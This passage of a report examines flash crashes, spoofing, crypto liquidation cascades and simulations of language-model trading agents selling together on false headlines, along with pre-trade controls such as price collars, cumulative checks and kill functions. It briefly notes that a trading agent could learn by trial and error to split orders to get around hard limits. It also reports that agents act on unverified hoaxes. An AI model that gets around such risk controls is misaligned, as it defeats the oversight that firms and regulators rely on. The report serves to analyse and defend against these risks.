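Researchers also disagree about how aggressively the algorithm sold. The data company Nanex argued that the algorithm never placed orders that would trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen, whom Kirilenko and colleagues cite, had data from the fund manager and found that half of its sell orders were of that kind.

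Almost five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in west London, with manipulating the E-mini market and contributing to the conditions behind the crash. His spoofing program placed several large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer, moved them whenever the price moved so that they rarely traded, and later cancelled them. This looked like heavy selling pressure to other traders, and Sarao could then buy at a lower price.

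On 6 May Sarao ran the program for more than four hours. Its orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20–29% of all the sell orders waiting in the market, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). Sarao agreed to pay more than $38 million and admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders that day.

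Sarao's admission does not settle what caused the crash. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he pleaded guilty to wire fraud over several years and to one count of spoofing, for orders placed in March 2014. The agreement lists 6 May 2010 among the days on which he used the program, but neither count required prosecutors to prove that it caused the crash. A defendant facing up to 30 years in prison also has good reason to accept the government's account.

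Aldrich and colleagues tested the claim with the full record of E-mini orders. They confirmed that sell orders far from the current price had increased in the hour before the crash, as the charges against Sarao implied. But on other days, such imbalances had almost no relation to later price movements. They think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and they find the joint report's explanation consistent with the data.

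The timing and size of the orders support the same conclusion. Sarao cancelled them at 2:40, a minute or two before the steepest fall began, and they were equivalent to roughly 3,100–3,700 contracts, compared with the 75,000 that the fund manager sold. But the fake orders could still have driven some buyers away earlier in the afternoon. Aldrich and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out if trading programs were watching orders that far from the current price.

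The best-supported explanation is therefore that a very large automatic sale hit a market already short of buyers. Sarao's orders may have made a minor contribution. This explanation has less independent support than it may seem to, because the joint report drew on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' analysis, and several of those researchers had worked for the CFTC. The study by Aldrich and colleagues is more useful confirmation because they bought their order data from the exchange.

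### Prices that the sellers were moving themselves

Trading systems usually treat the market as something outside them, taking in prices and volumes as data and adjusting to them. This works well while a system's own trades are small and other traders are doing different things.

A fund that estimates the cost of a sale normally considers only its own order. In the earlier example of a leveraged fund, selling $10 million of shares in a deep market lowered the price by 0.1%. Suppose five identical funds hold those shares and suffer the same first loss. When each sells $10 million, they sell $50 million in total and the price falls by 0.5%, as in the example's thin market. Each fund therefore loses $54 million, although it would have predicted a loss of $21.5 million from its own sales alone.

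In 2010 the execution algorithm treated trading volume as independent of its own sales, although those sales were adding to it. The risk models of 2007 had a similar flaw. They estimated how much a portfolio could lose using data from years when no one had been forced to sell a large portfolio like it in a few days.

A fund could correct its estimate if it knew how much the others held, but competitors don't publish their positions. According to Khandani and Lo, one likely cause of the 2007 losses was that funds didn't know how crowded these strategies had become. The long decline in the strategy's returns was a clue to the crowding, though cheaper trading and calmer markets had also reduced returns. Better information wouldn't necessarily help everyone, because a fund that knows its positions are crowded has a reason to sell before the others do.

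The funds of 2007 were alike because they used similar data and risk software. Nearly all active DXAP agents ran on the same language model in July 2026, and sharing a model could make trading agents alike in much the same way. Researchers have begun to test this in simulated markets.

### Forced closing on a crypto exchange in October 2025

On 10 October 2025, crypto markets had a record wave of liquidations after sudden news about tariffs. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the start to 20:50 UTC. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) reports that the exchange Hyperliquid liquidated about $2.1 billion of customers' positions between 21:16 and 21:27, an average of more than $3 million a second.

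A liquidation works properly only if someone takes over the position before the trader's collateral runs out. If prices move too fast for that, the exchange has a shortfall. Its last resort is auto-deleveraging, which means closing profitable positions on the other side of the market to cover the shortfall. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* divides the 11 minutes into 16 rounds of auto-deleveraging. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counts $2.047 billion of positions closed this way across 75 coins that day, with many accounts partly or fully closed within five minutes.

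A trader can therefore lose a hedge that is working. Suppose someone has bought $1 million of one coin and shorted $1 million of another, and both fall 30%. The gain on the short position should cancel the $300,000 loss on the other. If the exchange closes the short position after a 10% fall, the trader gains only $100,000 from it and loses $200,000 overall. The trader's own limits on exposure and leverage can't prevent this, because the exchange decides when to close the position.

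Hyperliquid's public records make this episode unusually easy to study, but they leave out some of the exchange's internal accounting and timing. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) notes this gap and reconstructs the event from trades, prices and account totals. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* replays the closures without modelling how market makers behaved, so it can't show how much of the price fall came from missing buyers. Evidence from Binance is weaker still. The exchange no longer publishes detailed liquidation records, so *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) had to infer forced selling within the day from other figures, such as changes in the number of open contracts.

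These studies show that traders who had borrowed heavily had their positions closed automatically under fixed exchange rules. The studies don't show that AI models chose those positions or started the selling.

The crash also showed little of a warning sign that researchers had hoped to use. Before some crashes, prices take longer and longer to settle after each small disturbance. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* covers seven crypto crashes between 2022 and 2025. Earlier work had found no such slowing in two of them, including this one. Both followed sudden tariff news, but so did the crash of April 2025, which did show the slowing.

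## Many AI agents acting on the same news

If thousands of trading agents run on the same few language models and read the same headlines, they may all place the same order within minutes, even if their owners don't know about each other.

Published designs use a small number of models. Of the 15 designs Wang and Saxena sampled, 12 used a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and 14 took in news. Some of the released code now supports newer models, but most of these come from the same few companies.

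The mathematics resembles that of the ten correlated strategies. Suppose each of N agents trades partly for reasons unrelated to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. If that part of its trading has variance σ², and any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the agents' average is

Variance = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join, because independent mistakes cancel out. The second stays the same regardless of the number of agents. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) estimated both terms for seven language models in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. The variance for a single model was 0.021, of which 0.010 would remain however many models were added, implying a correlation of just under 0.5. Adding more such models can therefore reduce the standard deviation by at most about 30%. Seven independent models would reduce it by 62%.

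### The false Associated Press tweet of April 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within minutes, US shares lost $136 billion in value, about 1% of the S&P 500, but they soon recovered.

Wang and Saxena blame the fall on automated systems that acted on a single unverified headline. The speed of the fall fits that explanation, but human traders and programs that follow only prices may also have sold. A language model can process a whole message and assess whether it is plausible, so it might be less likely than older software to act on a false report. Wang and Saxena first checked what protection the published designs contained, then tested this possibility.

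### What 15 published designs left out

Wang and Saxena rated each design on nine criteria. Four concerned market stress (seeing a crash coming, reacting quickly, containing losses and recovering), and five concerned resistance to manipulation. Of the 60 ratings for market stress, they gave no credit in 39, partial credit in 21 and full credit in none.

No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, took more than four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration. None of the designs both recorded where each news item came from and checked the item against a second source.

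Seven of the designs had released code, which Wang and Saxena audited with the help of Claude Sonnet 5.5. None of the seven enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither. Of the 63 ratings across the seven designs, 39 were the same for the code as for the paper. Most of the other 24 were better for the code, often only because research code that can't place orders can't do much harm.

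The individual scores are uncertain. When Wang and Saxena had a language model rate the papers separately, its ratings differed from theirs on 53% of the judgements. A rating of no credit means only that the paper doesn't describe a control, and a broker that connects the agent to a market may apply its own limits. The audit is therefore better evidence about the designs people can download than about the systems banks use.

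### How three models answered one headline

To find out how much harm the missing controls might cause, Wang and Saxena first measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. They gave each model 108 market situations, three times each. Every prompt described an account holding 300 shares in Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil and gave the stock's price change over the last five minutes, which ranged from −6% to +6%. Half of the prompts also included one unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The model had to answer with a single order.

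When the prompt contained the report, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position. Without the report, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if the shares were already worth 3% less than the account had paid. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

Wang and Saxena also replayed real hoaxes, including the 2013 tweet. When "the President" replaced Obama's name, DeepSeek sold in 99% of its answers and Gemini in 96%. With the original name, Gemini sold in only 28%, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the message a hoax. Gemini apparently relied on memorized information about the event, which would not help with a new false report.

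Luna was more careful, keeping its shares in 318 of 324 answers to this tweet and to a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, nearly always on the grounds that the news needed confirmation. But all three models sold every time when the false news was a company press release based on a hoax from 2000.

### A simulated market with 400 agents

Wang and Saxena then put agents that trade like these models into a simulated market for one share with a true value of $100. "Value traders" buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, trading 80 shares per second for every dollar of difference. Each agent starts with 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, at its own point in the cycle. An agent that sells places a single order.

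Without any agents, the false headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 400 agents, the price fell by an average of about 9.6% at its lowest point, whichever model the agents followed. In every one of these runs, it fell by at least 5%, which Wang and Saxena count as a flash crash. With DeepSeek agents, the share of runs that crashed rose from 2% with 100 agents to 30% with 150 and 92% with 200.

The volume of selling explains much of the fall. About 14 in 15 agents see the headline, so 400 DeepSeek agents sell roughly 112,000 shares in four minutes, or 467 a second. The value traders buy at that rate only when the price is $5.83 below the true value (467 ÷ 80). The rest of the fall probably occurs because the agents' orders arrive in blocks of 300 shares, and each share sold can move the price up to five times as far once the market becomes volatile.

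Agents can also worsen a crash that they didn't start. In another test, a large seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, much like in the crash of May 2010. The price fell by 9.2% without any agents and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. The fall was larger with the agents because DeepSeek tends to sell when the price has fallen and its position is losing money. These agents sold 66% of their investors' shares at prices at least 5% below the true value, and the investors ended up 6.9% worse off than if they had kept their shares.

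The table gives the average fall at the lowest point. The two controls are an automatic freeze and a set of limits outside the model, both explained below.

| Agents in the market | False headline | Large seller | False headline, both controls | Large seller, both controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 9.2% | – | – |
| 400 GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.6% | 9.2% | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.6% | 17.3% | 1.1% | 9.2% |
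| 400 Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.5% | 10.8% | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The 17.3% figure therefore applies to one model. Luna agents did not deepen the crash caused by the large seller, but an equal mix of the three models deepened it to 12.8%. The false headline, by contrast, had almost the same effect with every model.

### Why the exchange pause did not start

US exchanges pause trading in a share when its price stays at the edge of a permitted range. The simulation sets this range at 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds. Trading never paused in 300 runs with the false headline and 200 or 400 agents.

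The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price. If the price slides evenly from $100 to $92 in that time, the average ends at $96.80 and the lower edge of the range at $91.96, so the price is still just inside the range. A faster fall would have triggered the pause. The large seller's crash triggered it about twice per run, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened that crash from 9.2% to 12.9%.

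Two controls together removed nearly all of the agents' effect. The first freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls unusually far within 60 seconds, without calling the language model. The second caps each agent's position at 300 shares and stops the agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. The freeze alone was enough to produce the results in the table. With only the position and loss limits, the headline still crashed the market in 6% of runs, because agents sold before they had lost anything.

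The second control works because it stops the agent without selling its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a stop-loss that sold the position at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. Each round of sales pushed other agents past their own limits.

Even in an hour with no shock, the freeze halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. The simulation applied the controls to every agent. If only one broker adopted them, its customers' agents would stop selling, but other agents could still crash the market.

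### Agent numbers, order sizes and market depth

Wang and Saxena repeated the tests with DeepSeek's decisions and one change at a time. These are some of the results:

| Change to the simulation | Headline runs that crashed, 200 agents | Headline runs that crashed, 400 agents | Large seller's crash with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Twice the buying by value traders | 0% | 100% | 8.6% |
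| Half the buying by value traders | 100% | 100% | 31.6% |
| Headline reaches half of the agents | 0% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Agents decide every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 35.9% |
| Each agent has its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |

The last row is the most relevant to real agents, which follow many different schedules. In that test, the crash rate with 400 agents fell from 100% to 13% of runs, but 600 agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Order size mattered too. When each agent split its sale into four equal orders, 200 agents never caused a crash, but 400 always did. The tests suggest that the danger is real but that the number of agents needed to cause a crash could vary a lot.

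That number also grows with market depth. Selling $12 million of the simulated share over ten minutes lowers its price by 2.6%, so Wang and Saxena compare it to a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. Wang and Saxena note that 1,500 agents is only about 1% of the agentic accounts that Robinhood reported in September.

The comparison makes such a crash look closer than it is. Each simulated agent starts with $30,000 of one stock, while the average Robinhood customer with an agentic account had about $1,700 in it. Matching 1,500 simulated agents would take more than 26,000 of those customers, over a sixth of the total, with all the money in their agentic accounts in the same stock. Their agents would also have to react in a similar way within a few minutes. That seems unlikely now, but the number of these customers roughly doubled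 between early July and late September.

### Better models and shared information

Acting alike isn't always harmful. Ross and colleagues simulated trading in a share whose true value jumps from $100 to $120 and later drops to $90. Some traders are language-model agents that receive a rough estimate of the value, and the rest are "noise traders", who buy and sell at random.

As agents replaced noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely. With all the noise traders replaced, the average gap between price and value was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranking depended on how strongly each model traded on a given gap. When the shared information was accurate, agents that all bought an underpriced share corrected the price faster.

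Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight market comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high. In markets with only agents, the average gap between the price and the true value was five to seven times as large as in a market with only noise traders. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were a neutral mix, but with the misleading comments only 68% of Gemini's orders did so, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

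The experiment's design partly explains this outcome. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, and the market had no informed human traders who could profit by correcting the price. By contrast, Wang and Saxena assumed value traders who always know the true price and never run out of money, which should make their market more stable than a real one.

The two studies also treat the number of agents differently. In Wang and Saxena's market, each extra agent brings another 300 shares to sell, while the value traders' buying power stays the same. Ross and colleagues divide total orders by the number of traders, so the result depends on the agents' share of the market, not their number. They acknowledge that the effect of a larger population still needs testing. Neither study can therefore establish how many agents would endanger a real market.

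The claim about better models comes mainly from a separate test without a market. Seven models each responded to 64 trading scenarios, and Ross and colleagues removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and value. What remained was more similar between pairs of models that scored higher on general benchmarks. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If this holds more widely, firms that buy models from different suppliers would get less protection than they might expect.

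The finding is suggestive, but the evidence is limited. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they aren't independent, and the result probably looks more certain than it is. Weak models may also seem different from one another because their answers are more erratic. Each simulated market contained only one model, so the experiment didn't test whether a mix of strong models is more dangerous than a mix of weak ones. Sonnet was the most capable of the three models in the misinformation test and traded in the wrong direction most often, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

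### How similar real firms' agents are

Agents that share a model can still behave differently if their users give them different instructions. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, found that language models in a simulated stock market consistently followed the strategies they were given. Wang and Saxena similarly assigned their agents five investor types, such as a long-term saver and a day trader. The false headline then crashed the market in only 4% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents, but it still did so in every run with 400.

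Varying the agents' instructions also created a problem. Luna had not reacted to falling prices before, but the agents told to trade on momentum sold when the price fell. As a result, 400 Luna agents with mixed instructions deepened the large seller's crash from 9.2% to 12.7%.

Agents outside these simulations have often behaved less alike. In Barton and colleagues' replays, the Qwen models usually changed their choice of asset or direction when they faced the same situation repeatedly. The models in the Alpha Arena stock contests also differed widely from one another.

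These findings don't necessarily conflict with the simulations. In an ordinary market, a model has many reasonable choices, so small differences can change its decision. It has far fewer when an alarming headline appears about a share it already owns. Agents could therefore trade differently for months and still sell together when bad news breaks, so their everyday trades are a poor guide to how they would react to a shock.

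Large firms' systems are probably less alike than the simulated agents, because their AI mostly feeds into other software with its own limits and execution rules. But the FMSB describes a hypothetical case in which two bond dealers' learning agents react to the same signal by withdrawing their offers to buy and sell. That could cause a short, sharp price move without any language model or false news.

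### The Bank of England's warning and the FMSB's view

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave the speech *Agents of change* at a European Central Bank conference in Sintra on 30 June 2026 (Breeden, 2026). She warned that AI agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they responded similarly to the same prompts or triggers. She suggested further research into whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank was not proposing a rule.

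The FMSB had concluded in February that the potential for AI models to create market-wide risks "appears limited" at present, mainly because the models are not autonomous enough and people can intervene. It lists synchronised trading as a possible future risk.

The two bodies largely agree about how firms use AI today. Breeden said in her speech that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. In an April letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), she wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the speech cites the FMSB's review as its source on trading firms' use of AI.

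They differ more over what to do next. The FMSB sees no clear need for separate AI rules now, while Breeden said that existing frameworks were not built for autonomous agents and may need to change. The letter warned that the risks could increase rapidly. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* explains how this might happen. If AI systems start to outperform older models in tests, firms may rely on them more directly for trading decisions, which would increase the risk of correlated behaviour.

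The Bank's public warnings became more specific over the following months. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In November 2026 Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). This warning is compatible with his earlier statement, which described the situation in 2025. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them.

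The FMSB's reassurance also covers only wholesale markets, not retail agents such as those on Robinhood, which are closer to the ones Wang and Saxena simulated. Retail agents still control little money, so for now they are a more plausible threat to a thinly traded share than to a major market.

To study these risks, the Bank is working with the BIS and Germany's central bank on a simulation that began in June 2026. It will compare how language-model agents and rule-based software manage portfolios under controlled conditions, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). The researchers want to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. They will also examine how agents behave under stress and test ways of influencing them, according to the project's summary sheet. The simulation could fill a gap left by Wang and Saxena, whose agents trade only one stock. An agent with a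 whole portfolio might sell other assets to cover a loss, spreading the shock from one market to another.

The freeze in Wang and Saxena's simulation stopped only the AI agents, so value traders could keep buying and bring the price back up. A market-wide kill switch would stop those buyers too. A switch for AI agents alone would require exchanges to know which orders came from agents, and in its July report the Bank of England asks whether regulators can see enough of what these systems do to contain their collective behaviour.

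## Automatic limits between the system and the market

A market-wide switch would stop many firms at once, but each firm already has narrower controls on its own systems. Most are pre-trade controls, which act before an order reaches the market. The European requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, with small changes that appear in the version from its markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), also titled *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). The US equivalent is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight Capital broke in 2012.

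### Price and size

A price collar compares an order's price with a reference, such as the latest market price, and rejects the order if the gap is too wide. With a 5% collar and a market price of $50, an order to buy at $53 fails and one at $52 passes. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which introduced the US rule, gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. A price collar would stop the mistaken order, but a limit on size would let it through because it is for only two shares and is worth $4,000, the same as the intended order.

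A price collar doesn't detect a reasonably priced order for far too many shares. Its reference price can also move with the system's own trades. If each purchase raises the price by 0.5%, 20 purchases raise it by about 10%, yet each order passes the collar because it is close to the latest price. RTS 6 therefore requires collars to work over a period of time as well as on each order.

Two more checks cap the size of a single order, in money (maximum order value) and in shares or contracts (maximum order volume). They catch mistakes such as an extra zero typed by a trader, or a similar error by a sizing model. They miss a large total made up of small orders, as happened at Knight.

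### Speed and repetition

A message limit counts how often a firm sends, changes or cancels orders in a given period, and blocks further messages when the count is too high. It might well have helped at Everbright, whose software produced its unintended orders in a two-second burst. The check is less useful for a firm that normally sends many messages, because that firm needs a high limit. A message limit also misses slow errors, because a program that buys 500 unwanted shares every minute may send only one message a minute.

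A repeated-execution throttle counts how many times a strategy has run. After a set number of runs, it switches the system off until a designated staff member turns it back on. It eventually catches a slow loop, but it misses a bad decision that the system carries out only once, such as a trading agent choosing 5x leverage on a very volatile coin. It is also little use if the person who restarts the system hasn't found the fault.

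### Capital and losses

A capital threshold is a pre-set limit on the total value of orders, and any new order that would take the total over it is blocked. US brokers must set one for each customer, called a credit threshold, and one for their own trading. The SEC illustrated the need with a hypothetical faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A $10 million threshold would stop it in less than two seconds.

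The total has to include orders that have not yet traded. One commenter on the draft US rule wanted to count only completed trades, and others suggested calculations that would do less harm to liquidity. The SEC refused to wait for completed trades but let brokers discount open orders unlikely to trade.

That discount could fail in a crisis. Suppose a market maker offers to buy $1 million worth of each of 20 stocks and expects 5% of the $20 million total to trade. Its discounted exposure is $1 million. In a crash, sellers may accept all 20 offers at once. The SEC tells brokers to keep checking that their discounts are accurate, but data from calm days wouldn't reveal this problem.

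A loss limit stops a system once its losses reach a set amount. It acts later than the other checks because it triggers only after money has been lost, and a runaway buyer can delay it further by pushing up the price of the shares it holds. Suppose a program buys 50,000 unwanted shares, pushing the price from $50 to $52 and paying $51 on average. At the latest price it appears to have made $50,000, but when the buying stops and the price returns to $50, it has lost $50,000. When agents reached a loss limit in Wang and Saxena's simulation, halting them was far safer than selling their positions.

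### The kill function

RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue. To cancel only one system's orders, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. Compliance staff must have direct access to this kill function or be able at all times to contact someone who does. Cancelling orders doesn't prevent a faulty program from sending more, so firms also need a way to shut it down.

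A kill function can't reverse completed trades, and it can leave a fund with more risk than the fund intended. Suppose a fund plans to buy $500,000 of one stock and sell short $400,000 of another, and someone stops the system after the purchase. The fund then has a net position of $500,000 instead of $100,000. RTS 6 requires firms to have another way to manage such positions, and to be able to shut down without disrupting the market.

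### A 10,000-share order that becomes 50,000

Suppose a fund wants to buy 10,000 shares at $50. Its execution algorithm splits this parent order into child orders of at most 500 shares, so 20 child orders are enough. Because of a faulty loop, the algorithm instead sends 100 orders of 500 shares, one every ten seconds, for a total of 50,000 shares worth $2.5 million. The limits below are invented for this example.

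| Check | Limit | What the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | 5% from the market price | Each child order is close to the market price | Pass |
| Maximum volume, parent order | 20,000 shares | 10,000 shares | Pass |
| Maximum volume, child order | 500 shares | 500 shares | Pass |
| Maximum value, child order | $30,000 | $25,000 | Pass |
| Message limit | 100 a second | One every ten seconds | Pass |
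| Repeated-execution throttle | 200 child orders | 100 child orders | Pass |
| Capital threshold | $20 million | $2.5 million | Pass |
| Cumulative check | 10,000 shares for this parent order | The 21st child order would make 10,500 | Block |

A throttle set at 20 child orders would have stopped the loop, but it would also stop every larger order. The same algorithm needs 200 child orders to buy 100,000 shares. A cumulative check works for both small and large orders because it takes its limit from the parent order.

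The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, expects firms to have this check. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains that the check is meant to prevent loops in the executing algorithm, and that limits on individual child orders are not enough.

Rule 15c3-5 also requires US brokers to look for duplicate orders, but these would be difficult to detect here because the algorithm's child orders are supposed to look alike. The 21st may be identical to the 20th. One commenter on the draft rule feared that such checks would reject genuine orders. The SEC kept the requirement but gave brokers some freedom to fit it to each customer's normal trading.

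The cumulative check should add the shares already bought to those still on order. Counting every order sent would stop algorithms too early, because they often cancel a child order and send it again at a new price. The check should take both numbers from the exchange's messages, since the algorithm's own count may be what failed. If a confirmation goes missing, the check should treat those shares as still on order until the exchange confirms what happened to them. The missing message may then delay a purchase, but it can't cause the algorithm to buy the same shares twice.

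Cumulative checks can't detect an error in the parent order. If the fund needed only 1,000 shares and its sizing software ordered 10,000, all 20 child orders would pass. If a fault created new parent orders, each one would get a new allowance. The fund needs a limit on its total position in the share to catch that kind of fault.

### Hard and soft blocks

In 2024, ESMA and national regulators examined firms' pre-trade controls in response to a 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares, which began when a Citigroup trader overrode warnings and sent a mistaken order. ESMA wrote its briefing after this review. It found that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that practices often differed and were not always robust.

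ESMA distinguishes between hard blocks and soft blocks. A hard block stops an order that exceeds a limit, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader and monitoring staff that an order is approaching a limit. If a firm sets its hard limit at $1 million and its soft limit at $700,000, an order for $800,000 triggers a warning that the trader can dismiss, while the hard block stops an order for $1.2 million.

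European firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones. It advises making traders take an active step to dismiss a warning, such as retyping the order details. That may help when a person enters a few large orders. Nobody can respond to a separate warning for each of hundreds of orders a second, so fast systems have to rely on hard blocks.

ESMA does not count a check as a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it. Traders are also not allowed to split the $1.2 million order into two of $600,000 to get around the limit. A trading agent might discover order splitting by trial and error if its software reports each rejection and lets it try again. A limit on the agent's cumulative orders would prevent that too.

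The trading, risk management and compliance departments should set hard limits together. A trader can't loosen these limits, even with a colleague's consent, and any change must involve risk management and compliance. Individual desks may set their own soft limits if the firm trains them to do it properly.

RTS 6 lets a firm override a control to send a blocked order, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

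The US approach is somewhat more flexible. In the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), staff explain that a broker may raise a threshold that has blocked an order, if this is appropriate and the broker records its reasons. Only the broker providing market access can adjust a customer's limit during the day. The broker also can't let an excessive order through and then try to cancel it, because the order might trade first.

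### Testing, monitoring and annual checks

| Requirement | US Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar venue, for orders in securities | Investment firms that use algorithms to trade financial instruments |
| Limits on totals | Thresholds for each customer and for the broker's own trading | Market and credit risk limits, with controls on clients, traders, desks or the whole firm where appropriate |
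| Testing | Regular reviews of whether the controls work | Tests before an algorithm goes live and after substantial changes |
| Monitoring | Immediate reports of completed trades to surveillance staff | Live monitoring by the trader and an independent risk function, with alerts within five seconds |
| Annual duties | A review of the controls and a certificate of compliance from the chief executive | A self-assessment that risk managers write, internal auditors check and senior managers approve |

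RTS 6 requires a person chosen by senior management to authorise each new algorithm. Before the algorithm goes live, the firm must set limits on its orders and positions and on how many instruments and venues it can use. Firms must also record who made and who approved each material change. Rules like these might have led someone at Knight to notice the server without the new code.

The annual stress test uses twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. A test like this could expose a monitoring tool that falls behind in heavy trading, as Knight's did. But after six quiet months, twice the peak may still be well below the volume in a crisis.

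Five seconds is quick for a person, but at Knight's average pace it meant about 7,500 trades and more than $800,000 of losses. Live monitoring can shorten a long failure like Knight's, but a burst like Everbright's can be over before the alert appears.

RTS 6 also requires firms to compare their own trading logs with the records of exchanges and brokers, in real time if those records are available in real time. A real-time comparison could expose an error like the one in AllPath much sooner than a daily one.

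The main European development of 2026 was ESMA's non-binding briefing (ESMA, 2026). In the US, the SEC proposed in June to abolish Rule 611, which is meant to stop exchanges from trading at a worse price than one available elsewhere. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026), the proposal would also amend Rule 15c3-5 and other rules that refer to Rule 611. One part of Rule 15c3-5 exempts some order-routing services that help exchanges comply with Rule 611, so the amendment may only update that reference and leave the limits unchanged. In *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, Lyudvig (2026) reported in October that the wider changes could come in early 2027.

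### How AI fits into the rules

ESMA notes that neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the directive it supplements, specifically addresses AI. Both still apply, because they cover trading in which an algorithm sets any feature of an order other than the venue. A firm is therefore trading algorithmically if a language model chooses a trade and its size and a trader only clicks "approve", but not if the model only identifies an opportunity and the trader does everything else by hand.

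Testing is harder with AI. ESMA suggests that firms consider testing an algorithm again after they retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. If a firm uses another company's language model, the supplier may also update the model while the firm's code stays the same. The firm is still fully responsible for how its system trades.

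ESMA and the FMSB differ on how well firms need to understand their models. ESMA expects algorithms to be explainable and firms to be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. The FMSB argues that attempts to explain complex models will reach practical limits, so firms should focus on monitoring outputs and on independent controls.

The FMSB's approach makes more sense for stopping orders. A limit of 500 shares blocks a larger order whether or not anyone knows why the model generated it. An explanation is more useful afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to switch the system back on. An explanation would also help a firm choose its limits, since ESMA expects firms to consider the full range of signals that a model might produce. That range is very hard to predict for a language model that reads the news.

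The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on a list of high-risk uses. According to ESMA's February briefing, algorithmic trading is not on that list, but the EU reviews the list every year. A trading system that interacts directly with people may still have to meet the Act's transparency rules.

The US rule applies equally to typed and computer-generated orders, so a language model's orders need the same checks. FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, covers the market access rule and generative AI in separate sections of its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), and the generative AI section is new.

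These controls do little to protect a retail customer who uses a trading agent, because the US rule is meant to limit the broker's losses. SEC staff explain that when a retail broker reaches the market through a second broker, the second broker sets one threshold for all of the retail broker's orders combined. A customer's agent could lose everything in the account without coming near that threshold.

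### Controls outside the model

Pre-trade controls are separate from the AI so that a wrong output cannot loosen them. The FMSB warns that this protection would weaken if firms used AI in the controls themselves. The DXAP experiments support keeping limits in ordinary code, because users' written strategies often overrode a slider that only changed the prompt.

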